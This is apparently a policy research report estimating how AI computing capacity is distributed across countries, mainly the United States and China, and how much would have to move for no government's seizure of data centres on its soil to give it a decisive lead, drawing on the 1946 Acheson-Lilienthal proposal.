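# Where frontier AI computing capacity is concentrated, and what it would take to balance it across countries

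## Seizure by host states and the idea of balanced siting

Balanced siting is a proposed safeguard against a government seizing control of the most powerful AI systems. The data centres that train and run those systems would be spread across several countries, in proportions that prevent any government from gaining a decisive lead over the others by seizing the ones on its own soil. A board advising the US State Department developed the idea for atomic plants in 1946. It is relevant to AI because today's most capable systems need enormous numbers of specialised chips, and most of those chips are in the United States.

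### Data centres and compute

An AI data centre is a group of buildings full of computers for training and running AI systems. The computers use AI chips, which do huge amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel and are packed close together so that they can exchange data quickly. A common rack, or cabinet, from the chip designer Nvidia holds 72 of these chips and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air removes that much heat poorly, so pumps push liquid coolant through metal plates on the equipment. These figures come from *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an introduction by Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size and growth of AI's physical inputs. Its main example is Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus for the AI company OpenAI. The finished site will use about as much electricity as the population of Seattle,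 cost about $32 billion to build and equip, and take around two years to build.

Because power limits how many chips a site can run, analysts often state a site's size in gigawatts (billions of watts). An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and servers, cooling and other overheads roughly double that. A gigawatt can therefore support about half a million such chips.

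Compute is the processing capacity that the chips supply, and AI companies use it for training, inference and research. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well. A 2024 iPad Pro would need some 400,000 years to do the arithmetic that went into training Grok 4, a model from xAI. Inference, which means running a finished model, takes compute for every answer, so the number of copies an owner can run at once depends on the number of chips. Research also takes a large share. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, point out that a company runs experiments, generates artificial data and trains models it never releases before it begins the final training run for a named model.

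An owner can switch chips from one of these uses to another. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving users. A government that seized a similar fleet and stopped serving customers could roughly double the compute available for research and training without adding any chips.

Chips differ widely in speed, so counting them tells little. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, or H100e, which expresses any chip as a multiple of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, computes it as follows:

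H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ the same figure for an H100)

"Eight-bit" refers to the precision of the numbers, which is now common both for running models and for training them at the major companies. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many eight-bit operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

H100e is based on chip specifications, and actual performance can differ from them. Memory and the speed of communication between chips also affect how well a system runs a model. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6 times on an index that accounts for these factors, in a year when plain compute grew 2.6 times. Two countries with equal H100e could therefore have fleets that perform rather differently if one had much newer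 chips.

### Why a government can surround chips

A trained model is a file that its owner can copy to another continent, so a government that seizes one copy leaves the others in use. Each chip, however, sits in a particular rack and is useless without the power supply and cooling around it. Whoever controls the building decides who can use the chips, and a government that seizes them deprives everyone else of that computing capacity.

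Owners also cannot easily hide large data centers. The cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it, so Epoch AI considers the common comparison with the secret Manhattan Project "somewhat inapt". According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the institute's register of large sites covered 86 locations in September 2026, which together held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. An updated estimate in December put the register's coverage at 46%, and Epoch AI gives a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Even at the low end of that range, a large share of the world's compute is in a small number of places.

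A data centre's users can be almost anywhere, because distance adds little to the wait. A current model needs around ten seconds to write a thousand words, while a signal from Texas reaches Tokyo in about a twentieth of a second. This makes balanced siting technically conceivable, but it also means that a company or government can come to depend on chips in another country's jurisdiction. Satellites show only the outside of a site, and once it is running, outsiders often cannot tell who is using its compute.

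### The 1946 proposal

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study safeguards for atomic energy, and the committee appointed a board of consultants chaired by David Lilienthal. The board's *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which became known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, proposed that an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations should own and run all the dangerous plants in the world. The Authority could not hold a plant by force against its host country, because a UN guard would be "little more than a token". Its charter would therefore fix where plants and stockpiles stood, "so that a strategic balance may be maintained among nations". If one nation seized the plants on its territory, others would have similar plants on theirs, and "the act of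 seizure need not place them at a disadvantage". Seizure would also warn other nations, because the consultants estimated that a nation would need a year or more afterwards to make enough weapons to influence a war. Byrnes published the report as a basis for discussion, not as policy. Bernard Baruch presented a slightly altered version to the United Nations, according to EBSCO, but the attempt failed and the nuclear arms race followed, according to *The Baruch Plan*, a congressional study.

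The same reasoning applies to data centres, but it is less reassuring there. A country that seizes an atomic plant must still turn the plant's material into weapons, whereas the chips in a seized data centre are already running. The host would still need staff, software and models, and the owners might be able to withhold some of them, but the other powers could not count on a year's warning. They would therefore have to rely more on the balance of compute itself.

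The 1946 scheme was also weak during its transition, when the existing American plants would stay in the United States. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* presents this as a reassurance that, if the plan broke down, the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". A Soviet reader could take the same passage to mean that the plan would protect nobody else during those years. Any move towards balanced siting of AI would start from a similar position, with the United States again far ahead.

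### Hosts, seizures and blocs

The host state is the country where a data centre stands, whoever owns it. If an American cloud company runs a campus in Norway, Norway is the host. Hosting a data centre does not give a state full control over it. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and Nie, 2025) compiles data on 775 data-centre projects outside the United States to estimate how often the operator's nationality could expose a site to foreign legal authority. It concludes that building data centres at home does not secure a country's digital sovereignty if foreign companies run them.

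Seizure means that a host state takes physical control of data centres on its territory against the will of their owners or partners. It would be a seizure if Norwegian soldiers occupied the campus in Norway, locked out the company's staff and used the chips for their government, or if American soldiers did the same to an American company in Texas. If a company willingly hands its data centres to its own government, that is not a seizure unless a partner objects, but rivals abroad would face much the same imbalance, and the same arithmetic of shares applies.

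A seizure is decisive if it gives the host a lead in AI that the other powers, with the compute they have left, can neither close nor contain. Closing the lead means catching up in capability, while containing it means keeping the leader from exploiting it, for example through military deterrence, without catching up. A host that took nine tenths of the world's compute would very probably gain a decisive lead, but one that took a tenth probably would not if its rivals kept the rest and used it well. The threshold between these shares is uncertain, and the case for any particular distribution of compute depends entirely on it.

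Siting is balanced when no host could gain a decisive lead by seizing the compute on its territory. Four hosts with a quarter of the compute each would meet this condition if a quarter is too little for such a lead. This assumes that each state acts alone. An analyst may instead add together the compute of a bloc, a group of states expected to act together in a crisis. If two of the four hosts are close allies, they hold half the compute between them, and the siting may not be balanced. The United States and several of its allies already impose similar restrictions on exports of chip-making machinery, which is some reason to count them together. It is much less clear whether an alliance that holds over trade rules would also hold after one member had seized the others' chips.

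Each of these shares can refer to either the stock, which is all the compute already installed, or the flow, which is the new compute that arrives in a given period. The supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, adding 2 million H100e to that quarter's flow. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so chips from that year made up about two thirds of the total by its end. In most industries, a year's flow is a much smaller share of the stock. The AI compute sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine months since 2024. At that pace, the next twelve months would add about one and a half times as much compute as has been installed so far. A balanced distribution can therefore become unbalanced within a year unless the new chips follow the same pattern, and an unbalanced one can change fairly quickly without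 anyone removing installed chips.

### Sabotage, theft and export bans

Seizing compute differs from the other ways a government can gain on a rival in AI because the host gains exactly what the other party loses. Suppose that states A and B each have the use of 40 units of compute, and that 10 of B's units are on A's territory. If A seizes those 10, it has 50 and B has 30, a gap of 20, which is twice the size of the seized fleet.

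Sabotage destroys or disables compute without transferring it. If A's agents wreck the cooling and ruin the same 10 units, A still has 40 and B has 30, a gap of 10. Sabotage also does not require control of the territory where the compute is located, so B's agents could attack a site deep inside A. Spreading data centres over several countries limits the loss from any single attack but does not give any state the means to prevent one.

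Theft of model files does not change either side's compute. If A copies B's best model, both states have it, and each can run as many copies as its 40 units allow. The 1946 consultants made a similar distinction when they attributed the American lead to knowledge and physical facilities, and treated the sharing of each as a separate problem. For AI, a measure against seizure may make theft easier, because more sites in more countries could well mean more places from which a model might leak. Thousands of people from several organisations help build a large site, and Epoch AI notes how hard it is to vet them all.

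An export ban limits only the supply of new chips. If A makes chips and stops selling them to B, both states still have 40 units the next day, and the gap opens only as A adds new chips and B does not. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in this way since October 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly. Some chips still get through, and Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through the end of 2025. A ban also does not remove chips already in the other country, which are the ones its government could seize.

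Balanced siting addresses only the risk of a host seizing the compute on its own territory. Compute is now distributed very unevenly. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Governments and companies could change those proportions by moving chips out of the leading host, building new capacity elsewhere, or placing sites under the joint control of several states. How much compute would they have to move, build or share, starting from present shares, before no host's seizure would be decisive?

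## Where AI computing capacity sits and how it is measured

No public register lists the world's AI chips by location. Chip designers seldom disclose how many units they sell, and cloud companies seldom disclose what they install in each building. Analysts therefore estimate each country's share from chip sales, customs records, lists of known sites or the electric power that data centres can draw. Their estimates for the United States agree fairly well, ranging from two thirds to three quarters of the world's AI compute. Estimates for China vary more, mainly because nobody knows how many chips smugglers have brought in.

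### Chip sales

Analysts can estimate the number of chips each designer has sold from its revenue. If a company earns $30 billion from a chip that sells for about $30,000, it has sold about a million of them. Multiplying that number by the chip's speed relative to an H100 gives the total in H100e. Companies often report revenue for a whole product line and sell several chips in one system, so analysts need other evidence too. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* lists earnings reports, company disclosures, analysts' coverage and media reports as inputs.

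*AI Chip Sales Documentation*, by You, Somala and Edelman, describes a running world total of AI chip shipments and compute across the major designers, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. In January 2026 the total was more than 15 million H100 equivalents, and the chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City consumes, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

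This total counts every chip sold as still in use. Some older chips have surely failed or gone into storage, but the error is small because growth has been fast. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At roughly that rate, chips sold before 2024 made up only about a tenth of the stock at the end of 2025. Even if none of them were still in use, the total would be only about 10% too high.

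Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) also divides the chips by buyer, listing the largest American cloud companies, the AI developer xAI and a single category for Chinese customers. Epoch AI calculates from this data that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the compute by the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

That figure happens to be close to the American share in other estimates, but it counts chips by owner, regardless of location. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) notes that the data do not track who uses the chips either. Ownership data therefore cannot show how much compute each host country could seize.

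Ownership data also probably understate China's holdings. They leave out the smaller Chinese chip designers, four of which (T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon) supplied 19% of the AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. That share is by number of chips and comes from the market research firm IDC, as reported in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Smuggling causes a similar error. If a company in Malaysia buys chips and sends them on to China, analysts who rely on sales records will count the chips as Malaysian unless they correct for this.

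### Customs records

Customs authorities record what crosses a border, what it is worth and where it came from. An analyst can use these records to follow chips to their destination:

compute added in a country = imports − exports + domestic production

The last term matters mostly for China, which makes a good part of its own chips. Epoch AI applied this approach worldwide and in October 2026 published the shares given in the previous section, 72% for the United States and about 10% for China since 2022. Of the methods discussed here, this one comes closest to what a study of seizure needs, because it tracks the chips themselves and covers the whole world.

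Its weakness is that the product categories were not designed with AI in mind. The US Federal Reserve (2026) points out that most trade data use six-digit codes that mix AI equipment with other goods. The code for portable computers includes ordinary laptops, and the code for processors includes many chips unrelated to AI. More detailed codes can fail too. The United States has a ten-digit code for graphics processors, which include Nvidia's AI chips, but imports under it fall far short of what the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes for Nvidia.

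Many of these chips probably arrive inside finished servers, which have a different code. Mexico has become a major stop on the way. A study by the bank Banamex found that Mexico supplied 34.5% of American server imports in the first half of 2026, just behind Taiwan with 36% (Mexico News Daily, *Mexico moves past Taiwan as the top AI server exporter*). A chip can therefore go from a factory in Taiwan to Mexico, then on to Texas inside a server. An analyst who counted Mexico's imports but missed some of its exports would wrongly conclude that Mexico hosts a lot of computing capacity.

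False declarations cause a different kind of error. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares both countries' records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. An analyst who relied on the Malaysian records would count more than $3 billion of equipment as still in Malaysia. At tens of thousands of dollars per chip, that is roughly 100,000 chips, enough to noticeably inflate Malaysia's share of the world's compute but barely affect the US share.

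### Lists of known sites

Other researchers estimate the number of chips at individual sites from company announcements, news reports, permits and satellite images, then add up the results by country. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an analysis of one such dataset, found that the United States had about 75% of total performance and China 15%. It measured performance in 16-bit operations, a more precise number format than the 8-bit one used to calculate H100e, so its shares are not strictly comparable with the customs estimate.

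Lists of this kind depend on what companies and governments make public. The Federal Reserve uses Epoch AI's list and treats the Chinese entries as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure. This biases the lists toward the United States, where companies announce large projects to attract investors and customers, and local authorities publish permits.

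Information can be limited even for a famous American site. Epoch AI lists Stargate Abilene with a planned capacity of 2.2 gigawatts, of which 1.8 would power the computing equipment. These numbers come from outside analysts, who expect the site to have about 700,000 chips from three generations of Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI calls its performance figure for the site "a very rough estimate" because it relies on rumours about the newest of those chips.

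Researchers at the University of Oxford found AI chips in cloud data centres in 33 countries, only 24 of which had chips suited to training advanced models, according to Mreža's *Globalna AI računalna središta*, a Croatian article on their work. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, puts the number of host countries at 32. The Oxford figures don't measure how many chips each country has, and a count of cloud facilities can miss private ones that rent nothing to outsiders. They still help show how many countries could host a share of the world's AI compute without starting from zero.

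### Electric power

Power capacity gives a measure of sites whose chips are unknown. Grid applications, building permits and satellite photographs often show how much electricity a large data centre can draw. Deciding which data centres count as AI data centres is difficult, since most run websites, video streaming and ordinary business software.

Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, compiled an inventory of 9,946 data centres and looked for direct evidence of AI hardware or purpose-built AI facilities. Only 181 candidate records had such evidence. They then trained a statistical model on features such as power capacity, rack density and liquid cooling, and used the results to write rules for identifying similar sites whose owners had disclosed less. Each doubtful site got a weight between zero and one, based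 on how often it stayed in the AI group when they repeatedly varied the evidence. They used reported power figures where these existed, and otherwise estimated a site's power from the number of racks, the floor area or, as one of the last resorts, the number of chips.

By this method, the world had 13.8 gigawatts of AI-oriented capacity in 2024. The United States had 9.2 gigawatts, or 67%. Texas (1.9 gigawatts), Virginia (1.8) and Tennessee (1.1) together had slightly more than all countries outside the United States combined.

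The total is probably too high as a measure of AI compute. It is more than the roughly 10 gigawatts that Epoch AI estimates all AI chips needed a year later, when the stock was about three times as large. Part of the reason must be that Xie and colleagues include mixed-use sites, and their weights do not estimate how much of a site's electricity goes to AI. They estimate that the sites actually consumed 57.2 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average draw of about 6.5 gigawatts. Their narrow range of 54.8 to 59.1 terawatt-hours accounts for uncertainty about how the sites operate, but not about which sites belong in the group.

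The study's data give a rough picture of other host countries. The United States, China and South Korea together used 45.5 terawatt-hours, about four fifths of the total. Assuming South Korean power emitted around 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the study's emissions figures imply that China used about 9% of the world's AI electricity and South Korea about 4%. A similar calculation gives the United Kingdom about half a per cent. China's 9% seems too low, because its chips use more electricity than American ones for the same computing work, so its share of power should exceed its share of compute. The inventory probably omits Chinese sites that disclose little.

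### The estimates compared

| Estimate | Period | Measure | Coverage | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip owners, Epoch AI | End of 2025 | H100e by owner | Chips from five designers | 71% (five American companies, at home and abroad) | Counted as one group of customers |
| Customs records, Epoch AI | 2022 to mid-2026 | H100e by destination | World trade plus domestic production | 72% | About 10% |
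| Known clusters, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Early 2025 | 16-bit performance | Publicly known systems | About 75% | 15% |
| Oxford count, Mreža | 2025 | Countries with AI chips | Cloud data centres | Host | Host |
| Power capacity, Xie and colleagues | 2024 | Gigawatts | 9,946 data centres screened | 67% | About 9% of electricity (derived) |

The estimates of the American share differ by at most eight percentage points, although they use different evidence and refer to different dates. They could all be wrong in the same direction, but it is hard to think of an error large enough that the true share would be near half. The list of known clusters probably overstates the share because it covers China poorly. The power figure is older, and the American share has risen since.

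The United States received 60% to 63% of new compute each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI customs data reported in Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter. The newsletter is a weak source, but its figures fit Epoch AI's other estimates. If the world's stock tripled in 2025, the American share of all compute supplied since 2022 rose from about 62% at the start of that year to about 69% at the end. For that share to reach 72% by the middle of 2026, the world would have had to add about 9 million H100e in six months, which is in line with the recent growth rate.

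The American share has therefore grown by about ten points in eighteen months. If the United States kept receiving 78% of new compute and the stock grew 2.5 times in a year, the American share would reach about 76%. Balancing the distribution would require counteracting this trend as well as correcting the present imbalance.

Epoch AI's summary has no comparable figures by destination for countries other than the United States and China. Those other countries together have about 18% of capacity. If the Oxford count of 33 host countries is right, there are 31 of them, with an average of less than 0.6% each, though a few, such as South Korea, clearly have much more.

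### How much compute China has

China's AI chips are bought legally abroad, smuggled in or made at home. The smuggled share is the hardest to estimate. In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged the volume of smuggling to be fairly small but expected it to grow. According to Epoch AI, investigative reporters found widespread evidence of smuggling in 2024. In April 2025 the US government began requiring export licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. This gave Chinese buyers another reason to turn to smugglers.

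Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of all the compute in China. That implies China had about 2 million H100e at the end of 2025, or about 13% of a world stock of 15 million. If the estimate for the other two thirds is right, China's share would be about 11% at the low end of the smuggling range and almost 20% at the high end.

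The official Chinese figure is much lower. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, reports that data released at a Chinese industry conference put national AI capacity at 788 exaflops in June 2025. An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second, measured here in 16-bit format. An H100 does just under a thousandth of that, so 788 exaflops equals about 800,000 H100s. IDC expected 1,037 exaflops by the end of 2025, or a little over a million H100s, which is half of what Epoch AI's estimate implies. Smuggled chips could explain much of the gap, because their owners have good reason not to report them. The official count may also leave out some privately owned chips.

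*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, gives a higher estimate of about 2.8 million H100e, reached by two methods. One author added up the chips that Chinese organisations had bought, smuggled, made or rented abroad. Another, Nick Corvino, estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve the models it has. They compared results only after finishing. Their agreement is encouraging but not conclusive, since both calculations involve large uncertainties and the estimate is presented as accurate only to within a factor of ten.

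The ChinaTalk total includes chips abroad that Chinese companies use over the internet, which the Chinese government could not seize. In October 2026, the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimated that remote access would supply about 24% of China's compute by the end of the year, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). If the same proportion applied to ChinaTalk's total, about 2.1 million H100e would be in China itself, close to the 2 million that Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies.

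The Institute for Progress's own total is higher, at 4.6 million H100e in 2026, about a million of them abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. That leaves 3.6 million in China. The world's stock was also larger by then. If it grew by a factor of 2.6 to 3.3 a year from 15 million in January, it had reached 31 to 37 million by October, and China hosted 10% to 12% of it, only slightly above the customs estimate.

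Chip deliveries are one reason to suspect that the customs estimate is a little low. IDC counted about 2 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, including 678,000 from Nvidia and 572,000 from Huawei. Huawei's 910C is about three quarters as fast as an H100, so if most of Huawei's deliveries were 910Cs, they alone added more than 400,000 H100e. China's whole stock would have grown by only about that much if it went from 2 million H100e at the end of 2025 to 10% of the world total in mid-2026, yet Nvidia and others also delivered chips. This means either that China had less than 2 million H100e at the start of the year or that it had more than 10% of the world's compute by mid-year. A share between 10% and 15% fits the evidence best, though the top of the smuggling range would allow for one near 20%.

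Counting chips without regard to speed would also overstate China's share of computing capacity. Banyan Hill reports that China received about 18% of the world's AI chips by number between 2022 and mid-2026, but less than 10% of the compute. The average chip that went to China was therefore about half as fast as the average chip that went elsewhere.

Estimates of the American lead over China depend on the measure used. Tao cites American and Chinese shares of about 70% and 15%, a roughly fivefold lead, and a suggestion by the research organisation RAND that the lead in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold. The customs shares give a ratio of about seven. ServerNews reports a ratio of 16, but only for compute used to train AI models. The seven-to-one ratio is the most relevant for seizure, since it covers all kinds of chips and a government could switch seized chips from one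 use to another.

### The largest sites

The world's largest AI data centre in late 2026 is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China's best-documented large site is Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Horinger, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has about 7% of Colossus 2's compute.

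To reach this estimate, the researchers counted and measured the cooling units in satellite images, calculated how much heat these could remove, and inferred the buildings' electric power. The dense cooling at four buildings, three of them already operating, could support up to 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes two checks on this number, the 304 megawatts that the campus's substation can supply and the 230 megawatts that its backup generators can supply. Using estimates of Huawei's sales and of the delay between sale and installation, the researchers estimated that the buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.

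Those chips amount to 81,000 H100e and use the 170 megawatts of computing power now in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That would give Colossus 2 about 1.15 million H100e, which is 3% to 4% of the world's compute and roughly a third as much as all of China has, if the Institute for Progress is right about the Chinese total. Horinger has less than 0.3% of the world's compute. Epoch AI projects that it will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, far below what Colossus 2 has today.

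Horinger also shows why China's share looks larger in gigawatts than in H100e. The campus gets about 480 H100e from each megawatt, while the world's stock averaged about 1,500 in January 2026. The comparison is rough because the world figure may include cooling and other overheads, but Xataka cites a similar gap, with Nvidia's latest chips about 2.5 times as efficient as Huawei's. If every chip in China were like those at Horinger and China had 10% of the world's compute, it would account for about a quarter of the world's AI power use. China's actual share of power use is lower because it also has many Nvidia chips.

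No single site has enough compute to decide a contest between major powers. Epoch AI's register of 86 large sites covers an estimated 46% of the world's compute, so the average site holds about half a per cent. The imbalance comes from the number of large sites in one country, and planned campuses would widen that imbalance. Abilene could draw more than a fifth of the power that all AI chips needed in January 2026. The four largest campuses that Xie and colleagues expect by 2030, all American, would together draw about as much as all those chips needed.

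### A baseline for balancing

To calculate how much compute would have to move, this report uses the customs-based shares, which are the best available because they show where chips went and cover every country. It uses the January 2026 total of 15 million H100e and 10 gigawatts as a fixed starting point, although Epoch AI has kept updating its sales database since then.

| Host | Share of compute | H100e (January 2026 total) |
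|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 10.8 million |
| China | 10% | 1.5 million |
| All other countries | 18% | 2.7 million |
| World | 100% | 15 million, or about 10 gigawatts |

The shares run to mid-2026 and the total is half a year older, so the amounts per country are approximate and already too low. At the recent growth rate of 2.6 times a year, the world's stock would reach about 39 million H100e by January 2027, and every amount in the table would grow in proportion. Power would grow more slowly, to less than 26 gigawatts, because newer chips do more work per watt.

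The Chinese share is the least certain. If it were 15%, the extra chips would mostly be ones recorded in countries such as Malaysia, so the share of all other countries would fall to about 13% and the American share would hardly change.

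## Hosting, owning and using computing capacity

The baseline shares, 72% for the United States and 10% for China, count chips by the country where they are located. An analyst could also count them by the nationality of the companies that own them or of the customers who use them. All three counts give the same country for a data centre in Oregon that Google owns and uses for its own models, but they differ for many data centres outside the United States.

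One example is DayOne Nusajaya, a campus in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. According to Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026), it has an estimated 584,000 H100e, about seven times as much as Huawei's campus in Horinger, and the owner of the chips is unknown. DayOne, which runs the campus, earns 69% of its revenue from a customer it describes only as a technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* identifies this customer as probably ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Malaysia therefore hosts the chips, and a Chinese company is probably their main user.

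Owners and users also differ within the American industry. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and that share therefore includes much of what these two developers use.

### What each party can do in a seizure

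The host country directly controls the building. Its police or soldiers can lock out the staff, keep the power on and use the chips for the government. The owner's government cannot do that, but it can order the company to stop cooperating. The company might then withdraw its engineers, lock the management software and refuse to supply spare parts. The customer has the weakest position. It loses access as soon as the host cuts the connection, and any models or data it stored on the site may remain there.

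It is uncertain how well the chips would run without the owner's help. Many engineers know how to operate Nvidia chips, and much of the software for them is free, so a technically capable host could probably restart a seized Nvidia cluster. A cluster of Google's TPUs would be harder to restart, because far fewer people outside Google have worked with them.

These powers change the balance in different ways. Suppose a site in Malaysia has 10 units of compute that an American company owns and a Chinese firm rents. If Malaysia seizes the site, it gains 10 units and China loses 10. If the US government instead orders the company to stop renting to the Chinese firm, China still loses 10, but the company keeps the chips and can rent them to someone else, perhaps an American developer. The owner's government can therefore take compute away from a rival without controlling the territory, but only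 as long as the host country does not seize the site.

### American companies abroad

Richardson and colleagues looked at how often an owner's government might have this kind of power. International law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and, to some extent, what its companies do abroad. The United States and China both have laws that compel their companies to hand over data to the government, wherever the companies store it. A data centre that an American company operates in Kenya is therefore subject to Kenyan law and, through the company, partly to American law.

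In mid-2024, the researchers asked an AI search tool the same question about national computing projects for each of 193 countries, and checked the results by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total. They classed a company as an operator if it ran the site or sold cloud services from it. Few projects disclose how many chips they have, so they used investment as a stand-in for compute.

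American companies operated 18% of the projects, but these accounted for 48% of the investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56%. Projects operated by companies from the host country accounted for 11% of all investment, and those operated by Chinese companies outside China for about 1%. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment, so the American share may well be higher than 48%.

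Richardson and colleagues combined this result with an estimate that 54% of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. They added 48% of the remaining 46% and estimated that the US government could have legal authority over 76% of global capacity. The 54% comes from a count of large cloud data centres in general, and the American share of AI compute is higher. If the United States hosts 72% of AI compute, and its companies operate 56% of the 18% outside both the United States and China, the same calculation gives about 82%.

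That figure is a rough guide at best. The review combines planned and existing projects, and a dollar of investment buys different amounts of compute in different places. The data also end in 2024, before the largest deals in the Persian Gulf. Even where an American company runs a site, the US government may not be able to enforce an order there, because that depends on the company's cooperation and the host country's consent.

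American companies also take part in many projects that governments start to become less dependent on them. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of 185 government-backed AI projects, finds that more than three fifths disclose a foreign partner, and four fifths of those involve an American company. These companies' roles range from supplying chips to running the whole cloud service, so the index does not measure how much control they have. It does suggest that a host country would often need American help to maintain or expand a site that its own government paid for.

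### Chinese firms as remote users

Chinese companies, by contrast, own little AI compute in other countries but use a lot of it, mainly because of US export law. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips are going, according to guidance from BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to buy 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, but BIS returned the applications without a decision, ChinaTalk reports.

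Until November 2026, however, Chinese firms could rent the same chips without a licence. Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's planned capacity in contracts of five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Tencent, another large Chinese technology company, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips.

A single cluster can involve many jurisdictions. The Decoder reports that Aolani Cloud, set up by investors including the Singaporean firm K3 Ventures, has a holding company in the Cayman Islands and has rented Nvidia servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025. A planned expansion would give ByteDance access to about 36,000 B200 chips at a cost of more than $2.5 billion, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls*. Aolani says its customers do not own the chips or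 have any claim to them, so if Malaysia seized the servers, ByteDance would lose the use of them and have no property to reclaim.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates the total at between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The lower figure comes from press reports of particular rentals. The upper figure starts from about 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, a later and larger count than the January total in the baseline. Removing sales to China and to companies without a cloud business leaves about 16 million, and removing the compute that American AI developers use leaves about 11 million. A further deduction leaves about 9 million available to rent.

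The upper figure is the most Chinese firms could rent, and it would leave nothing for other cloud customers. King considers the lower figure more realistic if the reports are accurate. Other estimates are also near the bottom of the range, including the Institute for Progress's figure of about 1 million H100e for 2026. According to ServerNews, the institute forecast a rise to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, out of a Chinese total of 8.8 million. That would increase the remote share from just over a fifth to almost a third.

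ChinaTalk's estimates have changed more. In April 2026 it put remote access at more than a third of China's compute, but a new model in November reduced this to about a fifth. Rented chips matter more for advanced training because they tend to be in larger clusters. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese firms rent a third of their compute suitable for training the most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100e. This is roughly what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk warns that these numbers are only illustrative. An estimate of 1 million H100e for 2026 seems reasonable, but the true figure could easily be 50% higher.

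These estimates describe the situation before or just as the United States changed its export rules. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese firms access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The operator of a foreign data centre also needs American permission if it starts using chips it has already installed to serve a Chinese customer above that limit, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain that permission.

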